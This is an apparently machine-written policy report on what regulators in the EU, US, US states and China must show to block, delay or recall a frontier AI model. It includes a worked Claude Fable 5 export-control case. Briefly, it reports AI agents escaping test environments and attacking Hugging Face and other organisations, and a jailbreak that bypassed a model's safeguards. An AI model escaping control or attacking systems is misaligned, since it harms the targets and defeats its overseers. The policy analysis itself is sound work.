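# What a regulator must show to block or delay the release of an AI model

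## What does it mean to justify blocking or delaying a release?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies build these models in private and then release them outside the company, either to a few chosen partners, to the public through a website or app, or as files that anyone can download. In the United States, developers have mostly decided alone when to release their models, but that changed somewhat in June 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. It gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it shared with the authorities, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Two weeks earlier, an export control order had led its rival Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5, a model already in use, for every customer,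 according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

A government that stops a release keeps a company from selling a product and the public from using it, usually because of a harm that has not happened yet, so it owes some explanation. Axios observed in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that the US now had the power and the willingness to stop a frontier model, but no clear answer on who should decide, what evidence should trigger the decision, or how the public could tell whether the government had good grounds. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants have faced the same questions for decades, and lawyers have fairly exact terms for them.

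### What a regulator can do, and at what stage

A regulator can refuse a release outright, delay it, attach conditions (such as limiting access to vetted users or requiring a particular filter), or withdraw a model that people already use. In practice, these options overlap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, a 2025 policy paper, describes a "release gate" at which a refusal need not be final. If tests do not demonstrate that a model and its safeguards are acceptably safe, the regulator can require more tests, more safeguards or further training. The GPT-5.6 episode combined a delay in public release with a condition on who could have the model in the meantime, though formally it was a request.

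Withdrawing a model after release disrupts people who rely on it, but by then the regulator may have evidence from real use. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) suggests that recall orders may be particularly useful for frontier AI, because developers and regulators tolerate different levels of risk and developers may gain by keeping an unsafe model on the market.

The stage of release matters at least as much as the measure. The first stage is internal deployment, when only the developer's own staff and automated systems can use the model. The later stages are, in order, limited access for selected partners, a public service that runs on the developer's computers, and downloadable weights. Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what a model produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer can skip stages or stop at any of them.

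A reason to stop a model at one stage may not justify stopping it at another. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November 2026 account of two delays it had imposed on itself. The company had paused the general release of new models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous use. It had also limited the internal use of a model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. Better screening of public use does little to prevent a model from taking unauthorised actions inside the company. *Anthropic Delays Pre-training of Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks or More* (Mynavi News, 2026, in Japanese) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants authorities to have the power to halt training and internal use as well as general release.

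Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. A developer that runs a model as a public service can switch it off or fix it for all users at once, but it does not control the machines that hold downloaded copies. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that no one can roll back all existing copies, and that developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Users can also alter the model, retrain it and pass it on without the developer seeing, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts so much emphasis on what happens before release. A regulator that wants to prevent harm from downloadable weights therefore has to act on the evidence available beforehand. Waiting also has a drawback. The same paper cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six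 months to a year, so a closed model that a regulator holds back for a year may face a free rival of similar ability when it is released.

### Approval regimes and order regimes

In an approval regime, a developer may not release a product until a regulator permits it, as with new medicines in most countries. In an order regime, the developer may release the product unless a regulator orders otherwise, as with most consumer goods. If the regulator does nothing, the product is blocked only under an approval regime. Order regimes therefore rely on interim orders, which impose restrictions immediately and last until the regulator or a court reaches a fuller decision.

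People who call for regulation do not always make clear whether they want an approval regime or an order regime. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compares frontier models to aeroplanes and wants their release "blocked or reversed" if they do not meet high safety standards. An aeroplane needs a certificate before it carries passengers, so the comparison suggests approval. But the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a legislative proposal that his company, Anthropic, issued the same month, reads more like an order regime. Developers could deploy without asking permission, but an agency that found one of four violations could pursue fines, bans on further deployment or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

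Approval regimes often make the developer prove safety, and order regimes often make the government prove danger, but they don't have to. A legislature could write an approval law that requires the regulator to grant permission within 30 days unless it demonstrates a danger. In Anthropic's proposal, three of the four violations concern evaluations that are missing, superficial or conducted by an unsuitable evaluator. An agency could ban a developer's next model on those grounds without showing that any model was dangerous.

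### Burden, standard, reasons and review

The burden of proof decides which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle whether a model is safe. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put this in statistical terms. An auditor starts with a presumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The government must therefore produce the evidence if the auditor presumes that a system complies with the law, and the company must produce it if the auditor presumes that the system does not.

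The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be, which is separate from who bears the burden of proof. Civil courts commonly require that a claim be more likely true than false, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A law can put the burden on the government but set a low standard, or put it on the developer and set a standard that is nearly impossible to meet.

A statement of reasons is the regulator's written explanation of its decision. Its length does not show how strong the evidence is. A regulator with excellent evidence may publish a single sentence about national security, so a short statement does not prove that the decision was wrong, but it does make the decision much harder for others to check.

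The standard of review governs how closely a court examines the regulator's decision. A court might reconsider the whole question afresh. More often, at least on technical matters, it asks something narrower, such as whether the regulator followed the law and reached a conclusion that the evidence could reasonably support. A judge may then uphold the ban even if they would have allowed the release. The burden of proof can also shift when the company sues. The regulator may have had to prove danger in its own proceedings, but in court the company may have to prove that the regulator erred.

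### The parts of a justification

To fully justify stopping a release, a regulator might identify the harm it fears, describe the available mitigations, and explain why they would not be enough. People disagree about which of these the law should require, and some existing powers require much less.

A useful description of the harm sets out a threat pathway: who would act, what help they would get from the model, and what would follow. Naming a subject such as "biosecurity" is not enough. The description also has to address marginal risk, the risk that this release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools.

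Mitigations include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, vetting users, limiting access and monitoring. They belong in the justification because, as Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are running. The fourth violation in Anthropic's framework is based on this risk. It requires a risk assessment or independent evaluation to have found a significant risk of catastrophic harm "even taking active safeguards into account". "Active" safeguards are those the developer has in place. If a regulator had to consider every available mitigation, it would also need to explain why a better filter, or release to vetted users only, would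 not solve the problem.

For the harm, the definition that others have begun to borrow comes from California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers that Anthropic endorsed and that took effect on January 1, 2026. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that what a developer does with a frontier model, whether building, storing, using or deploying it, will play a material part in one of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

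- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). A developer can therefore point to a textbook that contains the same information, but not to a rival's chatbot.

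Other limits follow from the statute's wording. A thousand small frauds would not count as a catastrophe, because the harm must come from one incident. The second category covers conduct without meaningful human oversight, so it seems to exclude an attack that a hacker directs himself, using a model as a tool. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes in its analysis *SB 53* (2025) that a fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The statute quantifies the harm but not its probability, so "foreseeable and material" could describe a one-in-ten chance or a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

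The committee called the bill "very light-touch". It mainly requires developers to publish and report information, so the definition determines which risks they must assess but does not by itself give anyone grounds to block a model. The definition could later provide such grounds, because Anthropic recommends that a federal law with enforcement powers use one in line with California's.

### An invented case

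Suppose a developer wants to release a model as a public service, but some worry that it could help untrained people grow a dangerous virus. Researchers recruit 40 volunteers who have never worked in a laboratory and give them a harmless task that resembles one difficult step of the process. Twenty may use only the internet, and the other twenty may also use the model with its safeguards switched off. Four people in the first group succeed (20%), compared with eight in the second (40%).

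Suppose also that the law considers a model acceptable if it raises novices' success rate by no more than 10 percentage points. The best estimate of the increase here is 20 points. But the groups are small, so the approximate 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 43. The model may give novices no help or a great deal of it.

If the law requires proof at 95% confidence, the same results and the same 10-point limit lead to opposite decisions depending on who carries the burden of proof. If the government carries it, it must show that the true effect is above 10 points. It fails because the interval reaches down to minus 3, so the model is released. If the developer carries the burden, it must show that the true effect is no more than 10 points. It fails because the interval reaches up to 43, so the regulator refuses the release.

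The burden of proof matters most when the standard is demanding and the evidence is thin, as in much testing for rare and terrible events. If the standard here were only "more likely than not", the regulator would win even when carrying the burden, because the chance that the true effect exceeds 10 points is roughly three in four, with nothing else known about the model. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 13 and 27 points, and the regulator could refuse the release whichever side carried the burden, even at 95% confidence.

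The trial is evidence only about the harm, and only about one step towards it. A novice who gets through this step may fail at the next. The developer will also point out that the public version has a filter, which stopped 95 of 100 test requests. The regulator might answer that a patient user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of getting at least one through. The developer might reply that it closes accounts after three blocked requests, or offer to serve only laboratories that it has vetted. A regulator that still wanted to refuse the release would need to answer both points.

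If the developer planned to publish the weights instead, most of those replies would no longer apply. The filter and the account bans run on the developer's servers, so they do not protect downloaded copies, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. Given the same evidence from the 40 volunteers, a regulator could reasonably allow the service with conditions but block publication of the weights.

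## Which governments can stop an AI model today, and on what showing?

The European Union and China have standing powers to keep an AI model from the public. The US federal government has no such general power, and the American states that regulate frontier models mainly penalise developers for failing to disclose information. Of these, the EU has the most detailed rules on what a regulator must find and explain, although they are surprisingly loose about the most drastic measure.

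### The EU: from an expert alert to a recall

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is an order regime for general-purpose models, but it also places duties on developers of the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these developers must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and mitigate its "systemic risks". The Commission's examples of these risks, which Fortune (2026) quotes, are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include the last two.

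The European Commission acts through its AI Office and has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that advises the office. Under *Article 90* of the Act, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The alert must be "duly reasoned" and describe the relevant facts. The panel has to point to a particular risk from a particular model, but it needs only grounds for suspicion, and Article 90 sets no minimum probability or number of victims. The panel can also send an alert if it suspects that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, without alleging any specific danger.

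An alert allows the Commission to use its investigative powers after informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit, but does not itself restrict anything. Under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks "in particular", but not only, after an alert. It may also evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has requested is insufficient. It must consult the Board before either kind of evaluation. A request for access to the model must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

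The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedural rules for enforcement, allows that access to include the source code, the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off the logging that would record what the evaluators do. It may appoint outside experts after checking their contracts with the developer and its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. One of the Commission's later powers depends on what the evaluation finds.

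Before it requests a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make the commitments binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". A developer could, for instance, avoid a withdrawal by offering to restrict a model to vetted users. The procedure does not require the Commission to design mitigations that would make the release acceptable, so it is up to the developer to propose them.

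The power to stop a model is in *Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a developer to do any of three things:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- implement mitigations, where an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
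- "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" only to require mitigations. To restrict, withdraw or recall a model, it need only find the step "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, it could therefore take a model off the market without the evaluation or the substantiated concern it would need to require a better filter.

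Legislators are unlikely to have intended this. A court could avoid the result by allowing withdrawal only if compliance or mitigation has failed. It could also rely on proportionality, a general principle of EU law under which an authority must choose the least onerous measure that would achieve its aim. On that view, "necessary" already requires the Commission to explain why mitigations would not be enough. The Act's explanatory Recital 164, which Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) reproduces, does not settle the matter. It mentions mitigation "in the case of identified systemic risks" and then adds restriction, withdrawal and recall in the same sentence, so the condition could apply to the whole list or only to mitigation.

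Even for mitigations, the threshold is some way short of proof. "Serious" seems to refer to the size of the possible harm and "substantiated" to the evidence for it, but the Commission has to substantiate only a concern. In the invented trial with 40 volunteers, the model doubled novices' success rate, but the confidence interval included no effect. The Commission could plausibly call that concern serious. Two competent evaluators might disagree about whether so small a trial substantiates it, and no court has yet interpreted the phrase.

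Article 93 uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, the maximum fine is 3% of the developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A company that expected to earn much more than that from a model might still be tempted to pay.

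### Blocking a release before it happens

Withdrawal and recall apply to models already released, but the European Commission also has an interim power that it can use earlier. The procedural rules that add this power have been in force since August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before it opens proceedings for a fine, the Commission may order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". This requires both urgency, due to a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that on a first look the developer appears to have broken the Act.

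The second condition limits the power considerably. If a developer has tested its model thoroughly, reported everything and installed the safeguards the Act requires, and the model still looks dangerous, the Commission has no infringement to base an interim order on. It would have to use Article 93, which does not require it to find an infringement. A missing risk assessment might be enough of an infringement to support an interim order if the Commission can also show urgency and a risk of serious damage.

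A developer might also challenge the interim power itself. The Commission adopted these rules under two provisions of the Act that let it set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. A power to keep a product off the market seems to go beyond that. For competition and for online platforms (in the Digital Services Act), EU legislators wrote the power to order interim measures into the main law. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the rules merely organise an existing power. But the interim power has different conditions from Article 93 and takes the form of an order, which weakens that argument.

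### What the Commission owes the developer

Most of the AI Act's protections for developers come from an older law on product safety. Article 94 applies Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) to providers of general-purpose models, with any necessary adjustments. Any measure, decision or order must "state the exact grounds on which it is based". The authority must send it to the company without delay and tell the company what remedies it has and the deadlines for using them.

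The company also has a right to be heard before the decision, with at least 10 working days to respond. The authority can skip this step if the matter is too urgent, on grounds of health, safety or another relevant public interest. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. Article 18 doesn't set a deadline for that review, so a developer could miss a launch window while it waits.

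The requirement to state "exact grounds" is useful because a letter that mentioned only "security concerns" would hardly meet it. The Commission would presumably have to identify the risk, the legal provision and the facts it relied on. But Article 18 does not require the authority to prove its grounds to any particular standard, and it requires the authority to inform only the company, not the public.

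Developers have more detailed procedural rights when the European Commission wants to fine them than when it wants to remove their model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can then see redacted versions of the documents behind the findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file under confidentiality terms. None of them can see the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. The Commission granted these rights only in fine proceedings. A developer facing a withdrawal could still invoke the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone access to their own file, but it would have to argue about the details of that access.

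The Court of Justice of the European Union also has more power over fines than over withdrawals. Article 101 gives it "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase one. The Act has no equivalent for a withdrawal, so the Court can carry out only its ordinary review of whether the Commission acted lawfully.

### What the EU has done so far

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and by early December it had publicly confirmed using them only to request information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency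 measures*, had already reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies had received them. One set of questions covered security, external testing and monitoring after release. The other set went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

The AI Office calls technical "compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. The Commission needs little justification to request information and does not have to suspect that a model is dangerous. According to Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and the deadline, and warn of possible fines.

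The hardest questions so far have concerned AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that escaped from test environments over the summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies further questions on November 6, including how many incidents had occurred and which took place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

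A regulator that learns of incidents from newspapers would struggle to state "exact grounds" for withdrawing a model. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories note that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, and they want the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluating models to removing them from the market.

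The escapes also raise the question of whether the Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. If the courts accept the official's reading, the Commission could do little about internal deployment until something goes wrong outside the company. If they accept the lawyers' reading, it could not act on these incidents even afterwards, at least where the model was not yet on the market.

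In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Such proceedings could lead to fines but would not by themselves remove a model from the market.

Virkkunen has suggested a much simpler test. According to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she said that a company should not put a system on the market if it says the system is very dangerous. She was giving an opinion, not interpreting the Act. A company's own warning would be useful evidence against it, but a rule that relied on such warnings would penalise candid developers and reward those that kept quiet.

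### The US federal government: a voluntary review

Congress has not given any federal agency the job of approving frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with developers, but it cannot forbid a release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, created a voluntary 30-day review and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The thresholds for the review are classified, and the government has not published the framework that followed the order.

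On paper, the government doesn't have to make any findings, because it makes no formal decision. The developer chooses whether to take part and, if officials raise concerns, whether to wait, so nobody owes the developer or the public a statement of reasons. A company could challenge a formal refusal in court. But American courts generally review final agency actions, and a request that a company agrees to follow probably isn't one.

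Critics call the arrangement de facto licensing, which the White House denies. The denial is legally correct, because the order does not make it illegal to release a model without permission. The critics are concerned with what happens when a developer refuses a request. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 just after an export control order had taken Claude Fable 5 offline, so it had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion.

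Two episodes are not much evidence, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to wait. A clearer test would be a developer that declined the review, released its model and suffered no consequences. Even then, outsiders could not tell whether the government had wanted to review that model, because they cannot see the thresholds.

The order is also a weak legal basis for stopping a determined developer. A president can direct federal agencies to use the powers Congress has given them but cannot create a new power to ban a product, and a later president can revoke the order. To compel a company, officials have to use some other law, as they did with export controls.

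### The US states: the ban that legislators dropped

California came close to prohibiting the release of some dangerous models in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The ban would also have applied to a developer's internal use of the model for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

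Developers would not have needed an agency's approval to release a model. The state's attorney general would have had to sue, and a court could then have ordered the developer to stop. As the plaintiff in a civil case, the attorney general would ordinarily have had to show that the risk was more likely than not unreasonable, but not that a catastrophe was more likely than not. A 1% chance of mass death could well be unreasonable, particularly if a cheap safeguard would have removed it.

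"Unreasonable risk" comes from negligence law, where courts weigh the probability and gravity of a harm against the cost of avoiding it. Supporters liked the standard because judges have long experience with it and it adapts as technology changes. Opponents worried that a developer could not know before a release what a court would later consider unreasonable, especially for a kind of disaster that has never happened. Both points seem partly right. Courts usually apply negligence to accidents that have already occurred, with a victim and a known cause, but here they would have had to judge the risk in advance.

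Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued mainly that it selected models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

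One of those violations, a large developer's failure to comply with its own published framework, comes closer to a release standard than the rest of the law. If a company promises not to release a model that exceeds some level of danger and then releases it, the state can seek a penalty by proving that the company broke its promise, without proving that the model was dangerous. But the company writes the promise and can make it weak, and the penalty comes after the release.

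New York made a similar change. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 banned deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. From January 1, 2027, the law instead requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, with fines for those who don't.

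Illinois's SB 315 also relies on disclosure, and adds audits. An audit can produce better evidence than a company's own account because someone else has checked it. For example, it could reveal that a developer had skipped a test it claimed to have run. But an audit does not give the state the power to delay the model's release in the meantime.

Officials in the three states therefore need to show that a document is missing, false or ignored, which is much easier to prove than that a model is too dangerous. They don't have to decide how much danger is too much. The information they collect could one day support a decision to block a model, if some other authority had the power to do so.

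### China: a filing that works like a licence

China has the closest thing to an approval regime for AI services now in operation. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require companies to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the system with its provincial offices. The Measures do not apply to companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover internal deployment.

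The company has to supply the evidence. A 2024 technical standard from a Chinese standards committee lists 31 risks, most of them about content, from subverting state power to discrimination and privacy infringement. It requires testers to ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of sample questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

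These figures give developers an unusually clear target, but they don't measure catastrophic risk. A model that gave one dangerous answer in 20 could pass the refusal test, even if that answer explained how to make a weapon. And a model could fail because it discussed politics too freely, even if it posed no danger to life. The CAC can therefore keep a service offline because the company failed to meet the standard, without describing how the model might cause a disaster or estimating the probability of one.

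China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which the generative AI rules incorporate for filing, give officials 30 working days to act on a filing. If the paperwork is complete, they must accept the filing and publish it. If it is incomplete, they must refuse it and tell the company why. Provincial offices also conduct a fuller review of the model itself before a service can launch, but neither set of rules requires them to explain why they judged a model unsafe.

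China's general law on administrative licensing might give a company a stronger right. Under that law, an authority that refuses a licence must give written reasons and tell the applicant of its right to appeal or sue. But the government calls this process a filing, not a licence. A filing normally just notifies the authorities, whereas a company cannot lawfully launch without completing this one. A court might therefore treat it as a licence and require reasons, but if it accepted the government's label, the company could be left without any. The CAC publishes a list of the services that have completed the process, 302 of them by the end of 2024, but not of those it rejected.

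## What did the US government show when it cut off Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to get Claude Fable 5 taken offline. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries. The order lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named a legal ground for it, but the government published no evidence, and most of what outsiders know about its reasons comes from unnamed officials and Anthropic.

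### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against dangerous requests, especially in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

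The government knew about Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic also says it had the government's explicit approval to release the model. In the same article, an administration official complained that Anthropic knew someone might get around the safeguards and released the model anyway. Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that possibility at the launch, because it doubts that any developer can make a model fully resistant to such attempts.

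On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

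Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and took effect at once. According to reports from that week, the 90-minute deadline was set in the earlier phone call, when no legal order existed. Some later accounts, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), attribute the deadline to the letter instead.

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg report *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, and would last until further notice. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

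Officially, Americans could keep using Fable 5. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that evening.

### The terms of the return

The government restored access to Mythos 5 first. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees, to organisations listed in an annex and to those organisations' foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but the government could choose who received it, which it could not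 do with a public service like Fable 5.

Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Accounts differ about Mythos 5. Anthropic and Spencer Fane, a law firm, say the controls on both models were lifted, while the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says the settlement keeps Mythos 5 within approved US organisations. Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5.

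Lutnick's letter of June 30 lists three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

The department may impose the licence requirement again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic would struggle to know when it had broken a promise to be "proactive", and "should circumstances change" covers almost anything.

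Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and offered the government wider access to future models before release. Lutnick announced on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. President Trump's executive order of June 2 had ruled out requiring such approval.

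### Which harm?

Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report on the letter carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg's reporters also saw a copy and wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The reports can both be right, because Lutnick named the category of risk that the regulation mentions but left out the facts that would connect it to Fable 5. Anthropic also said that the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

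This threat pathway is incomplete because it identifies who would act, but not how they would get the model, what help the model would give them or what damage would follow.

Officials gave journalists a different reason for concern. They worried that anyone who got around Fable 5's safeguards could use the model for cyberattacks. That danger has little to do with nationality, since an American criminal could exploit a jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy. Yet the order, as written, let the American keep his account while it locked out Anthropic's foreign engineers. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Fable 5 would have stayed online in the United States with the same weakness. The order dealt with the jailbreak only because Anthropic had no narrower way to comply.

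The government may have had another reason. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access. A source close to Anthropic said that the entity was a global telecoms firm and that the company had revoked its access without any such threat.

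This reason fits the legal ground much better than the jailbreak does. It would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since a gap in Fable 5's safeguards is not new evidence about a version that already had fewer safeguards. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. If so, Anthropic had no chance to answer what may have been the government's best argument.

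### The evidence, and who saw it

Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence. Anthropic reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis of the order. US officials had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today. They felt they had "proof", according to a Politico account summarised by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

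Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a fuller official answer in July, when members of a House committee questioned him. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, the testing centre elsewhere in the department. He did not say what CAISI had found before the order.

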